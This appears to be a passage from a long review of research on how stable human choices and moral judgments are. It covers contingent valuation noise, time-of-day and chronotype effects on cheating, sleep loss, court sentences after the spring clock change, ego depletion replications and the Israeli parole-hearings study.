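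The questionnaires' stability doesn't mean they are better at measuring what people would choose. A person can describe themselves as cautious for twenty years without being especially cautious. Bagaïni and colleagues found that attitudes, reported behaviour and task choices were barely related, with average correlations of around 0.1 or less. Poor reliability explained very little of the disagreement. So someone predicting Ruth's choices can't simply replace her unstable answers about particular gambles with her stable answer about risk in general.

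### Putting a price on a forest

Public goods such as clean air and protected forests have no market price, so economists often estimate their value by asking people. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a change, such as a plan to protect a forest, and ask people whether they would pay a stated amount for it, perhaps through a higher tax. They vary the amount between people and use the share who agree at each amount to estimate how much the plan is worth to them. In some surveys, they instead ask each person for the most they would pay.

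In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between plans that differ in several ways, including cost. Suppose one plan protects 20 more square kilometres of forest than another but costs a household $30 more a year. A household that values each square kilometre at $2 a year gains $40 worth of forest for $30, so it prefers the larger plan by $10. Researchers estimate the value per square kilometre by comparing how strongly area and cost affect people's choices.

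These estimates can be more stable than the choices they are based on. In the logistic model, two of the household's answers differ 21 per cent of the time if the noise is equivalent to $5, and 47 per cent of the time if it is $20. In both cases the household values a square kilometre at $2, and researchers with enough answers would arrive at that figure. Greater noise weakens the influence of area and cost equally, so their ratio stays the same.

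Contingent valuation is less forgiving. Suppose that every household would pay $20 for a plan, and that the chance of agreeing to a price t is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 20)/s))

When the noise level s is $5, only 2 per cent agree to pay $40. When s is $20, 27 per cent do. Average willingness to pay is often estimated as the area under this curve from a price of zero upwards, which equals s · ln(1 + exp(20/s)). That gives about $20.10 in the first case and $26.30 in the second. Noise makes more people agree to prices that are too high and more people refuse low ones, but these errors don't cancel out because the calculation stops at zero. The median, the price at which half the households agree, stays at $20. In this example, a retest in which people were simply more distracted would make the forest appear nearly a third more valuable.

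The amount of noise can also change during a survey. Later answers should become more consistent as people learn what the options mean and get used to comparing them, but less consistent as they get bored. If both happen at once, consistency may hardly change.

In the gambling experiments, learning seems to have outweighed boredom. Spicer and colleagues found that people grew more consistent over four rounds in one experiment and over twelve rounds, totalling 900 choices, in a longer one. An earlier study by Hey, *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, found a general increase in consistency over five rounds, but with large differences between people.

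As people became more consistent in Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, they also became less likely to choose the gamble with the higher average payout, by 1.7 percentage points per round. They increasingly chose whichever gamble was less likely to pay the lowest amount. They may have discovered that they disliked risk, or got tired of weighing three payouts against three probabilities and settled on a shortcut.

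In a survey about protecting forests, a shortcut would do more damage than random error in the answers. Someone who gets bored halfway through and then always picks the cheapest plan will look perfectly consistent. Taken literally, those later answers mean that protecting the forest is worth nothing to them. Checking whether people repeat their answers would not reveal the problem, because this person would repeat theirs more reliably than someone who was still thinking about each choice.

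### Are moral judgments more stable?

The reversal rates for gambles look somewhat higher than those for moral judgments, but the difference may come from the response options. In Spicer and colleagues' experiments, people's two answers differed 19 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the sacrificial dilemmas after a week. People choosing between gambles had to take a side, whereas the volunteers judging the dilemmas could choose the midpoint of the scale. Another 11 per cent of the dilemma ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. If those volunteers had been required to pick a side and had chosen at random, half of these ratings would have reversed, bringing the rate to about 20 per cent.

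The kidney questions allow a closer comparison because they also forced a choice, much like a discrete choice experiment without a price. Two answers from the same person about a difficult pair of patients differed roughly 20 per cent of the time over two weeks, compared with about 30 per cent for Agranov and Ortoleva's hard gambles within 45 minutes. In both cases people were almost perfectly consistent when the answer was obvious. Since the researchers deliberately picked some questions to be hard, the gap may only reflect which questions they picked.

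The correlations suggest a much larger difference, with 0.66 for the dilemmas and a reliability of only 0.25 for the risk tasks. This may be partly because people disagree less about small gambles than about pushing a man off a bridge, which would lower the correlation even if they changed their answers no more often. The tasks also vary widely in length and scoring, and many of the retests came years later rather than a week later. The reversal rates are therefore the better guide, and they give little reason to think people are much steadier about right and wrong than about money.

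## Do time of day and lack of sleep shift moral judgment and choice?

Some of this instability could come from when people answer or how well they slept, but the average effect of time of day appears to be small. In pooled studies of cheating, people cheat about as much in the afternoon as in the morning. Choices in sacrificial dilemmas barely differ between morning and late afternoon, or between afternoon and the middle of the night. Missing a whole night's sleep may matter more, but few studies have tested this with moral questions, and most of those are small.

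Some studies measure cheating, others moral judgment, and others willingness to help. Someone who lies about a die roll for money may still think lying is wrong, so a finding that people cheat more at midnight is no evidence that they would judge Ruth's kidney patients differently then. Nor would a change in cheating or judgment show whether people become less willing to help a stranger.

### The body clock and sleep pressure

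Alertness depends on sleep pressure and the body clock, or circadian rhythm. Sleep pressure builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock raises alertness by day and lowers it at night, however long the person has been awake.

*Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making* (Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which both the body clock and sleep pressure affected reaction times. Thirteen adults stayed awake for 39 hours, propped up in bed in dim light and eating the same snack every hour. Every two hours, they did a test in which they pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared. Their reactions stayed fairly steady for the first 16 hours, slowed during the night, and were slowest in the morning just after their usual waking time. They then sped up again through the late morning and afternoon, even though the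 participants had been awake even longer. The body clock can explain this recovery, but sleep pressure can't. Sleep pressure can explain why their reactions were still slower than at the same hours the day before, when the body clock was at the same point in its cycle.

A person's chronotype is their tendency to be most alert early or late in the day. Researchers call the early types larks and the late types owls. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) describe a "synchrony effect", in which larks often perform best early in the day and owls best late.

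If tiredness makes people behave worse, time of day should affect larks and owls differently. By late evening, larks have been awake for many hours and their body clock is also lowering their alertness, so both effects should worsen their behaviour. Owls have also built up sleep pressure from hours awake, but their body clock is raising their alertness. If sleep pressure has the stronger effect, owls should also behave worse in the evening than in the morning, but the decline should be smaller than in larks. If the body clock has the stronger effect, owls should behave better in the evening. If the two effects are about equal, time of day should make little difference to owls.

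### Four experiments on cheating

The best-known claim about morality and the time of day comes from Kouchaki and Smith's *The Morning Morality Effect* (2014). In each of four experiments, people could earn more money by lying, and they cheated more in the afternoon than in the morning.

In the first two experiments, students saw a square for one second, with 20 dots scattered on either side of a diagonal line, and said which side had more. They earned 5 cents for every answer of "right" and half a cent for every "left", whether or not they were correct. The left side clearly had more dots in 34 of the 100 trials, so Kouchaki and Smith counted an answer of "right" in those trials as cheating. In the third experiment, people recruited online chose between sending a partner a true message, which earned them 25 cents, and a false one, which earned them 50. In the fourth, people looked for two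 numbers that added up to 10 in each of 20 grids, ten of which had no such pair, and earned 5 cents for every grid they said they had solved.

| Experiment | People | Measure of cheating | Morning | Afternoon | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 students | False answers of "right", out of 34 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 62 students | The same | 15.7 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 102 adults | Share who sent the false message | 43% | 65% | 0.5 |
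| 4 | 48 adults | Impossible grids "solved", out of 10 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The effect sizes come from the published averages and standard deviations, except in the third experiment, where a standard formula converts the odds ratio of 2.41 into a d of about 0.5. The effects are medium to large by the usual convention.

Students chose their own sessions in the first two experiments, so the less honest ones may have preferred afternoons. Kouchaki and Smith therefore randomly assigned people to morning or afternoon in the other two. Some people then dropped out (27 of 130 in the third experiment and 20 of 70 in the fourth), which could have made the groups different again. In the fourth experiment, at least, people who were more willing to excuse their own wrongdoing were no more likely to drop out.

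In the dot experiments, Kouchaki and Smith found no significant difference in mistakes between morning and afternoon when the right side clearly had more dots. If tired students were just making more mistakes in general, they should have made more on those trials too.

They explain the results by ego depletion, the hypothesis that using self-control drains a limited resource. Their direct evidence for this is mixed. In the third experiment, afternoon participants reported more mental fatigue than morning participants. To measure weakened self-control, the experiment also asked participants whether they wanted to read a celebrity magazine or a book review. In the afternoon 59 per cent chose the magazine, compared with 41 per cent in the morning, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, students filled in the missing letters of words that could be completed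 as "moral" or "ethical". They produced an average of 0.65 such words in the morning and 0.23 in the afternoon, so they may have been thinking less about morality later in the day.

Four significant results out of four are surprising in samples this small. If cheating rose by half a standard deviation in the afternoon, each experiment would have had roughly a 40 to 60 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance, and all four would have done so only about one time in 18. Either the true effect was larger, or luck, flexible analysis or unpublished failures contributed to the results.

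### Larks and owls

A rival team, Barnes, Gunia and Sah (2014), argued in *Morning People Are Less Ethical at Night* that the effect depends on chronotype, meaning whether someone is a morning person (a "lark") or an evening person (an "owl"). They describe two experiments. In the first, held in the morning, volunteers did a task similar to the number grids, and owls were more likely to cheat than larks. About one in five larks and well over half of the owls cheated, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Virtuous Rhythms*. On its own, this could mean that owls cheat more at any hour.

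The second experiment could separate the two explanations. The researchers randomly assigned people to a session between 7 and 8:30 a.m. or between midnight and 1:30 a.m. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning more money for higher numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports should average 3.5.

The next table gives the average reports and a rough estimate of the share of people who lied. The estimate assumes that every liar reported a six and everyone else told the truth, so the average is 3.5 + 2.5q, where q is the share of liars.

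| Chronotype | Early morning | After midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Larks | 3.86 (14% liars) | 4.55 (42%) |
| Owls | 4.23 (29%) | 3.80 (12%) |

Larks lied more at night and owls more in the morning. With equal numbers of larks and owls, the average would have been about 4.05 in the morning and 4.18 at night, so a study that ignored chronotype would have found almost no effect of time of day.

The experiment doesn't directly contradict Kouchaki and Smith, whose afternoon sessions ended at 6 p.m. Few people are at their best at 1 a.m., so owls' behavior then may not predict their behavior at 4 p.m. well.

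Smith and Kouchaki (2014), the original authors, replied to the challenge in a two-page paper, *Does the morning morality effect hold true only for morning people?*. Smith later joined a team that tested the question with new data. In *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making*, Ingram, Ay and colleagues (2016) gave number grids to 72 students, whom a self-report questionnaire classified as 30 larks and 42 owls. Students tested in the afternoon or evening falsely claimed to have solved an average of 2.52 grids, against 1.84 for those tested in the morning. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The effect of time of day did not differ significantly between larks and owls.

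Ingram and colleagues also measured the body clock more directly. They took hair follicles from some of the students at three times of day and used the activity of two clock genes to work out whose clocks ran early and whose ran late. By this measure, larks cheated three times as much in the evening as in the morning, and owls tended to do the opposite. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire was too crude to pick up a real biological effect. They may be right, but this analysis covered 24 people, only eight of whom were owls, and those eight were split between morning and later tests. The difference among the owls was not significant, and one or two unusually honest or dishonest people could have produced it.

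### Larger studies of cheating

By the late 2010s, other teams had tried to reproduce the morning morality effect, with mixed results. In *No effect of time of day on dishonest behavior*, Jiang, Gong and colleagues used a meta-analysis to combine results from 32 samples totalling 6,792 people. The average effect was g = 0.056, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.136. A positive figure means more cheating later in the day, so the data are consistent with anything from a very slight fall in cheating to a small rise as the day goes on.

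An effect of 0.056 is small. In Kouchaki and Smith's third experiment, 43 per cent of people lied in the morning and 65 per cent in the afternoon. From the same morning share, an effect of 0.056 would raise the afternoon share to only about 45 or 46 per cent, and an effect at the top of the interval would raise it to 49. A single experiment would need about 10,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, over a hundred times as many as took part in most of the original experiments.

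Jiang and colleagues also ran new studies. In a randomised experiment, 315 students reported slightly higher die rolls in the afternoon, a difference that just reached significance. In another, 559 male prisoners said whether they had spotted the differences between pairs of pictures, including pairs for which this was impossible. The prisoners cheated more in the morning, but the difference just missed significance. Among a further 1,720 people from the general community, the correlation between the hour and cheating was −0.035. The clearest sign of more cheating later in the day came from one of three tasks given to only 72 students.

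The meta-analysis deserves some caution because it is a conference poster that apparently never became a full paper, and it doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 32 samples. Adding a missing study or two would be unlikely to raise the average from 0.056 to 0.5, but it could well change whether the effect appears to be zero or just very small. An average near zero is also consistent with the pattern Barnes and colleagues reported, since larks and owls could be shifting in opposite directions.

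More recently, *Nighttime Ethics* (Dickinson, 2026) reports a preregistered within-person study in which 105 young adults made the same kinds of choices online between 3 and 5 p.m. and between 3 and 5 a.m., two days apart. The order was randomized, so about half started with the night session. The study excluded people with strong morning or evening preferences, so the night session came at a bad time for nearly all participants. They rated their sleepiness at 7.4 out of 9 at night and 4.0 in the afternoon.

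In one task, people rolled a die and reported the result for up to $5, and only the experimenter lost out if they lied. In another, they flipped a coin ten times and earned a dollar for each head they reported. Another participant got the rest of the $10, so lying took money from that person.

People lied a little in both tasks at both times. At night, more of them reported the roll that paid the full $5, but they did not report more heads. They reported an average of 5.56 heads in the afternoon and 5.33 at night, and honest reports would average 5 at either time. Dickinson concludes that tiredness increases lying only when the lie seems to have no victim.

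The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Dickinson's main measure for the die task was the average payoff, which did not change significantly. The share of people claiming the full $5 was an exploratory measure, one of seven outcomes in the main results. With seven independent outcomes, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one will look significant by luck alone. People were also more likely to claim the full $5 in their second session, whatever time it was held, and this effect was about as large as the effect of answering in the middle of the night.

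The coin result rules out a wider range of effects. Given its margin of error, answering at night is unlikely to have raised the average number of heads reported by more than about a third of a head.

### The same dilemmas at 9 and at 5

Cheating studies show whether people act on a temptation, but researchers have to ask people to find out whether the time of day changes what they think is right. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017) gave 60 students in Padua a set of moral problems at 9 a.m. and a comparable set at 5 p.m. Each set had 12 sacrificial dilemmas and eight everyday temptations, such as stealing or telling a convenient lie. The students said whether they would do the act, then rated how morally acceptable it was from 0 to 7. Forty took a nap around midday.

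The students' choices in the sacrificial dilemmas did not change. Among those who stayed awake all day, 56 per cent would sacrifice one person indirectly, such as by diverting a trolley, in the morning and 53 per cent in the afternoon. For direct killings, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, the figures were 12 and 9 per cent. The data were more than 30 times as probable if time of day had no effect on these choices as under the alternative the researchers tested.

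But the students did rate the sacrifices as less acceptable in the afternoon. Among those who stayed awake, the average rating fell from 2.7 to 2.4 for the indirect killings and from 2.0 to 1.9 for the direct ones. The students also became more willing to commit the everyday violations, with yes answers rising from about 38 to 48 per cent across all three groups (those who stayed awake, those whose naps included dreaming sleep and those whose naps did not).

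This last result isn't clear support for the morning morality effect, because every student answered at 9 a.m. first and at 5 p.m. second. Cellini and colleagues varied the order of the problem sets but not the order of the hours, so the rise may come from having already worked through 20 similar problems. They acknowledge this and suggest that a convenient lie may have seemed trivial after the morning's problems, in which students had to decide whether to kill people.

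The naps provide partial evidence against tiredness as an explanation. Students who napped felt less fatigued in the afternoon, but their choices shifted no differently from those of students who stayed awake. The students who stayed awake reported about the same sleepiness and fatigue at 5 p.m. as at 9 a.m., so the study mainly tested the effects of an ordinary day at university and couldn't have shown much about tired people.

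Dickinson's study fills some of this gap because the order was random and the participants were sleepy. Its third task was a trolley dilemma with real money. Varying numbers of other participants had their earnings on the main track and the side track, and the person deciding could pull a lever to divert the trolley onto the side track. People chose to save the larger group's earnings about three quarters of the time, and the hour made no detectable difference. Fewer than 10 per cent of choices were plainly immoral (such as diverting the trolley toward the larger group's earnings), and that share didn't change detectably at night either, although people took longer to decide.

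Dickinson had expected night to bring out people's habits, making those with looser ethics behave worse and those with stricter ethics behave better. The data did not support this. Grouping people by how willing they say they are to take ethical risks therefore shows no sign of opposite reactions cancelling out, though people could still differ in some other way.

Losing a few dollars is much less serious than losing a life or missing out on a kidney, and neither study included a second session at the same hour for comparison. Still, Dickinson's study had a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, so it should have shown some trace of an effect if being awake at 4 a.m. consistently changed how people weigh harm to one person against harm to several.

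### Risking a loss late in the day

The largest study of how time of day affects choice is about risk. Bedder, Vaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Risk taking for potential losses but not gains*, analysed data from a smartphone game in which people made 30 choices between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, both in points. In 11 choices, people could only win points, and in another 11 they could only lose them. In the other eight, the gamble could lead to either a win or a loss.

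The researchers took 2,599 people who played on two different days and compared each person's game at the later hour with their game at the earlier hour. If time of day affects risk taking, the change should be greater when the two hours were further apart. About half of the players played the earlier-hour game on the later date, so practice can't explain the results as it could in Padua.

People took more risks with losses later in the day, with a correlation of 0.057 between the gap in hours and the change in risk taking. For gains, the correlation was −0.004, and the data were about 40 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

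A correlation of 0.057 is tiny. It means the hour accounts for about 0.3 per cent (0.057 squared) of the variation in how people's risk taking changed between games.

Knowing the hour would hardly help anyone predict what a particular player would do. The gaps between a player's games had a standard deviation of 3.4 hours. If the effect grows steadily with the hour, a 12-hour gap would shift risk taking by about 0.2 standard deviations of the changes between games. If those changes also follow a bell curve, about 58 of 100 people who played at 9 a.m. and again at 9 p.m. would take more risks with losses in the evening, and 42 would take fewer. With the average gap of 4.3 hours, the split would be 53 to 47.

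The evidence from these 2,599 people is also weaker than the statistically significant result suggests, because the Bayes factor in its favour was only 1.6. Bedder and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis, and they describe the effects as small. A second analysis, of the first games of 26,720 people, gives stronger evidence that the effect exists. The correlation between the hour and risk taking for losses was 0.037, with a Bayes factor of over 650,000, but a sample that large can provide strong evidence for an effect too small to matter to any one person.

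To find out what was changing, the researchers fitted a model in which losing L points feels as bad as L raised to the power α. The average α was 0.82, so losing 60 points feels less than twice as bad as losing 30. A coin flip between losing 60 and losing nothing feels about 12 per cent less bad than a certain loss of 30, so people lean toward the gamble. Later in the day, α fell slightly. With an α of 0.75, for example, the coin flip would feel 16 per cent less bad than the certain loss.

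The model also has a term for how random people's choices are. This did not change with the time of day, so there was no sign that people chose more erratically in the evening. This result bears more directly on whether preferences are unstable than the shift in risk taking does. It agrees with Spicer and colleagues' finding that people's choices between gambles were no less consistent across days than within a day.

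Bedder and colleagues can't say whether the body clock is responsible, because people played whenever they liked, and someone playing at 9 p.m. is more likely to be at home, in company or drinking. They also did not record chronotype, and the points were worth no money.

### Going without sleep

The effects of late hours on risk taking don't seem to be a milder form of the effects of severe sleep loss. Bedder and colleagues cite research in which sleep deprivation made people take more risks with gains and fewer with losses, the reverse of their own findings for late hours.

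Findings on sleep loss also conflict. Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues' 13 volunteers also did the balloon task, with each pump adding to an imaginary prize. They pumped most around midday on the first day and least after 29.5 hours awake, so losing sleep seemed to make them more cautious. Other researchers have found that a night without sleep makes people bolder. In one study, a week of short nights increased financial risk taking, but staying awake for 40 hours did not. Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues suggest that the different tasks and schedules may explain the disagreement, and that real money might have changed their result. Small samples could also explain much of the disagreement.

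In *The Effects of 53 Hours of Sleep Deprivation on Moral Judgment* (Killgore et al., 2007), 26 adults judged dilemmas when rested and again after more than two days awake. Without sleep, they took longer to decide about the most emotional dilemmas, those that involve harming someone directly, but not about the others. Some also became more willing to accept solutions that went against their moral beliefs. People who scored high on an emotional intelligence questionnaire changed less. Since everyone gave their rested answers first, repetition may also have contributed to these changes.

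A single night without sleep seems to have less effect. In *The Impact of One Night of Sleep Deprivation on Moral Judgments*, Tempesta and colleagues (2012) found little change in the judgments themselves. Cellini and colleagues say their own result is consistent with earlier research on sleep deprivation, and conclude that moral choices are not sensitive to short-term changes. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for small effects, because a study with a few dozen people would usually miss a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

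The most striking claims about sleep loss concern helping. In *Sleep Loss Leads to the Withdrawal of Human Helping*, Ben Simon and colleagues (2022) found that volunteers in a laboratory said they were less willing to help other people after a night without sleep than after a normal night. In a larger group keeping sleep diaries, people were less willing to help on days after they had slept badly. In a database of more than three million donations to American charities, giving fell by about 10 per cent in the week after the clocks went forward in spring, when many people lose up to an hour of sleep. There was no such drop in states that don't change their clocks.

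The laboratory study is the best evidence that sleep loss was the cause, but it measured only what people said they would do. The donations are real behaviour, but a 10 per cent fall is large for one lost hour of sleep. The clock change also makes the evenings lighter, which may get people out of the house and away from their computers. Comparing states with and without the change controls for the season, but not for the lighter evenings.

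People are not necessarily less helpful at a time of day that doesn't suit them. Solomon and Zeitzer (2019), in *The impact of chronotype on prosocial behavior*, approached 100 adults in a public place and studied the 81 who agreed to take part. Participants gave more of their time when the hour was further from the one they preferred, and how sleepy they felt made no difference. This makes it harder to assume that the synchrony effect applies to helpfulness. It does not refute Ben Simon and colleagues, because feeling drowsy in the street is very different from missing a night's sleep.

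### Sentences after the clock change

Court sentences are a good place to look for effects of sleep loss on real moral decisions with serious consequences. *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (Cho, Barnes and Guanara, 2017) compared the sentences American federal judges gave on the Monday after the spring clock change with those they gave on other Mondays. Between 1992 and 2003, sentences were about 5 per cent longer on the Mondays after the change. The date of the clock change doesn't depend on which cases are before the court, so the comparison seemed close to a randomised experiment.

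Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, reanalyzed the data and disputed the result. The difference was significant only because of how Cho and colleagues had transformed the sentence lengths and which cases they had excluded. It was not significant with methods Spamann considered better. The original study had also looked at only one aspect of harshness, and another aspect pointed toward leniency. Spamann then tested the claim on sentences from 2004 to 2016, which Cho and colleagues had not used, and found that sentences on the Monday after the clock change were shorter on average.

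This last test is the most damaging, because no choice made in analysing the first period could have affected it. There is only one such Monday a year, so the original result rested on 12 days of sentencing. A few unusually serious cases on those days could have raised the average sentence even if no judge was tired.

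## Does a long run of decisions change the next one?

Making many decisions in a row probably changes the next one much less than people commonly believe. Having too much to deal with while deciding may matter more. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that a long run of decisions lowers the effort or quality of later ones. Its most famous evidence comes from judges, as in the clock-change study, and has faced similar challenges.

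### Two explanations of decision fatigue

The older explanation, ego depletion, is that self-control draws on a limited resource that hard choices use up. In its simplest version, people who have run low on this resource do worse even at unrelated tasks, can't fully compensate by trying harder, and recover through rest or perhaps food.

The newer explanation is that thinking hard is unpleasant and becomes more so the longer it goes on, partly because the mind could be doing something else. No mental resource runs out, so tired people can still think carefully, but they need a better reason to. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) express this idea in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* using rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather and weigh information only while the expected benefit outweighs the mental effort.

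Suppose a nurse has to decide whether a caller with chest pain needs urgent care. The theory gives a formula much like the model of noisy choice used for Ruth:

P(urgent) = p · exp(u1/c) / (p · exp(u1/c) + (1 − p) · exp(u0/c))

Here p is how often the nurse rates such calls urgent, u1 and u0 are how good the ratings "urgent" and "not urgent" would be for this caller, and c is the cost of information. If p is 30 per cent and "urgent" is the better rating by 1, the nurse chooses it 76 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.5, 54 per cent at a cost of 1, and 41 per cent at a cost of 2. (In the full theory p also responds to the cost, but this example holds it fixed.) A higher cost pushes the nurse toward her usual rate of 30 per cent, whereas more noise in Ruth's model pushed her choices toward 50–50.

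Both explanations predict that people fall back on an easy or habitual answer after a long run of decisions, and that a break helps. A large reward or a more interesting case should also restore careful thinking if effort has merely come to seem less worthwhile, but should do little if a resource has run out. In the first case, people should also think less carefully whenever something else competes for their attention, even at the start of the day.

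### The rise and fall of ego depletion

Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term in *Ego Depletion* (1998). In their best-known experiment, 67 hungry students came to a room that smelled of freshly baked cookies. Some ate cookies and chocolates, some had to eat radishes, and others skipped the food. Then they tried to solve puzzles, not knowing that the puzzles were unsolvable. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the chocolate eaters and 21 for those who had skipped the food. In another experiment, students who had made a personal choice about giving a speech also gave up sooner, which suggested that choosing drains the same resource as resisting chocolate.

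A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of the hypothesis and found an average effect of d = 0.62. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate an effect. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) cites a 2013 estimate by Carter and McCullough that corrected for this bias and put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25.

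Two large projects then tested the hypothesis with new data. In 2016, Hagger and Chatzisarantis coordinated 23 laboratories, which tested 2,142 people. Some participants had to press a key when a word contained the letter "e", but hold back if another vowel was nearby. All participants then did a second task that required concentration. The effect was d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

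Baumeister and Vohs replied that the letter task probably hadn't depleted anyone. In earlier versions, people first spent several minutes crossing out every "e", which gave them a habit to resist when the rule changed. The replication left that stage out. The objection was reasonable, and Vohs, one of the hypothesis's main defenders, later led a project that could answer it. Vohs and colleagues (2021) had 36 laboratories test 3,531 people, using procedures chosen to be a fair test of depletion. They found an effect of d = 0.06. The data were about four times as probable under no effect as under an effect of the size they expected, around d = 0.3.

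The defenders still have some evidence. When Vohs and colleagues included the participants their rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and it was larger among people who reported more fatigue. But an effect of 0.08 is still tiny. A randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen fresh one 67 per cent of the time if the effect were 0.62, but 52 per cent of the time if it were 0.06.

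These results weaken Kouchaki and Smith's explanation for more cheating in the afternoon. They are less informative about a full day's work, because the laboratory tasks lasted minutes rather than hours.

### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known evidence from a full day's work comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, collected 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days over ten months. Most were on parole requests, and the rest on smaller requests, such as removing a tracking device. Judges decided about 23 cases a day, spending six minutes on each. They stopped for a late-morning snack and lunch, which split the day into three sessions.

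At the start of each session, the judges granted about 65 per cent of requests. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. All eight judges granted more requests at the start of sessions than at the end.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that mentally depleted judges choose the easier option, which is to leave the prisoner where they are. Favourable rulings did seem to require more work. They took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long. If this explanation is right, a tired judge could refuse more requests without becoming harsher on crime. Nearly half of the refusals were postponements, which the researchers counted as refusals because they also left the prisoner's situation unchanged.

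The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. The number of cases since the last break predicted the rulings better than the number of minutes did, so making decisions may be more tiring than the passing of time, but the two measures were closely correlated (0.72). The researchers did not measure fatigue, hunger or mood, and because the judges ate during every break, they can't separate the effects of food and rest.

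Parole board members had apparently not noticed the pattern. When the researchers asked 16 of them about the order of cases, 15 said it made no difference, and the other thought a prisoner's chances improved during a session.

The drop to nearly zero depends partly on where the graph stops. Few sessions were long, so the last positions contain few cases. The published graph covers the first 95 per cent of cases in each session. Danziger and colleagues acknowledge that the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 if the graph covers only the first 80 per cent.

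The effect is still suspiciously large. According to Glöckner, a fall from 65 to 5 per cent corresponds to an effect size (d) of 1.96, about three times the 2010 estimate for ego depletion and more than 30 times the 2021 one. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens as saying that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45". This is a good reason to look for another cause, though it doesn't prove the finding wrong.

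### Did the weak cases come last?

If weak cases tend to come at the end of a session, approvals will fall even if the judge never tires. This confounding by case order can bias any study that uses a case's place in the queue as a measure of fatigue. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order was effectively random, because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived and the judges knew nothing about the next case.

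Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disagreed, after interviewing people who took part in the hearings and analysing additional data. According to Chatziathanasiou's summary, they found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases, and 15 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 35 per cent of those who had a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

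By these figures, having a lawyer can explain only part of the decline. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, approvals would fall by 20 points, from 35 to 15 per cent. Other kinds of sorting would have to produce the rest.

Danziger and colleagues replied that they had added legal representation to their analysis and that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. Lawyers rarely had more than one client on the same day, so they had little opportunity to put their best cases first. For five days, the researchers also had records of which prison each prisoner came from, and on all five, prisoners from the same prison appeared both before and after a break.

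The reply makes it unlikely that lawyers explain the whole pattern. But five days is only a tenth of the sample, and Glöckner and Chatziathanasiou note that Danziger and colleagues did not say how much the effect shrank once they took lawyers into account.

### A judge who never gets tired

Glöckner showed that approvals can fall during a session even if the cases come up in random order and the judge treats them all alike. He simulated a judge who makes no errors and is never hungry or tired, but avoids starting a case that would run into the break.

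The simulation begins with 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 per cent deserve a favourable ruling, the same share as in the real data. Each case gets a random length, averaging 7.37 minutes for favourable rulings and 5.21 for unfavourable ones. The judge takes the cases in order until the next one would push the session past 60 minutes, and that case becomes the first of the next session. Glöckner calculates the share of favourable rulings at each position.

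The share of favourable rulings starts at about 45 per cent and falls steeply toward the end of the session. When five minutes remain, only 12 per cent of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 per cent of unfavourable ones, so only about 13 per cent of the cases the judge could still finish are favourable. Longer cases wait until after the break, so the next session begins with an unusually high share of approvals. The ruling affects when the judge hears a case, but the timing has no effect on the ruling.

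This explanation requires the judge or a clerk to have some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges had no such information. Glöckner therefore ran another version, in which the judge simply stops after the case that goes past the time limit, and this alone produced no decline. But favourable rulings tend to take longer, so they are more likely to cross the limit and are overrepresented among the last cases in a session. Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5 per cent out of their graph. When Glöckner also left them out, and let similar rulings follow each other slightly more often than chance, approvals fell by about 15 points.

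Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points, but not for all of the original result. Time management can't easily explain why judges granted 65 per cent of requests in the first case of the day, since they are unlikely to have held long cases over from the day before.

More recent data from the same parole boards suggest a smaller effect. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, and kept the last cases in each session. Approvals fell from about 60 to 30 per cent. After adjusting for the prisoner's record, the judge and the presence of a lawyer, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or 14 points over ten cases.

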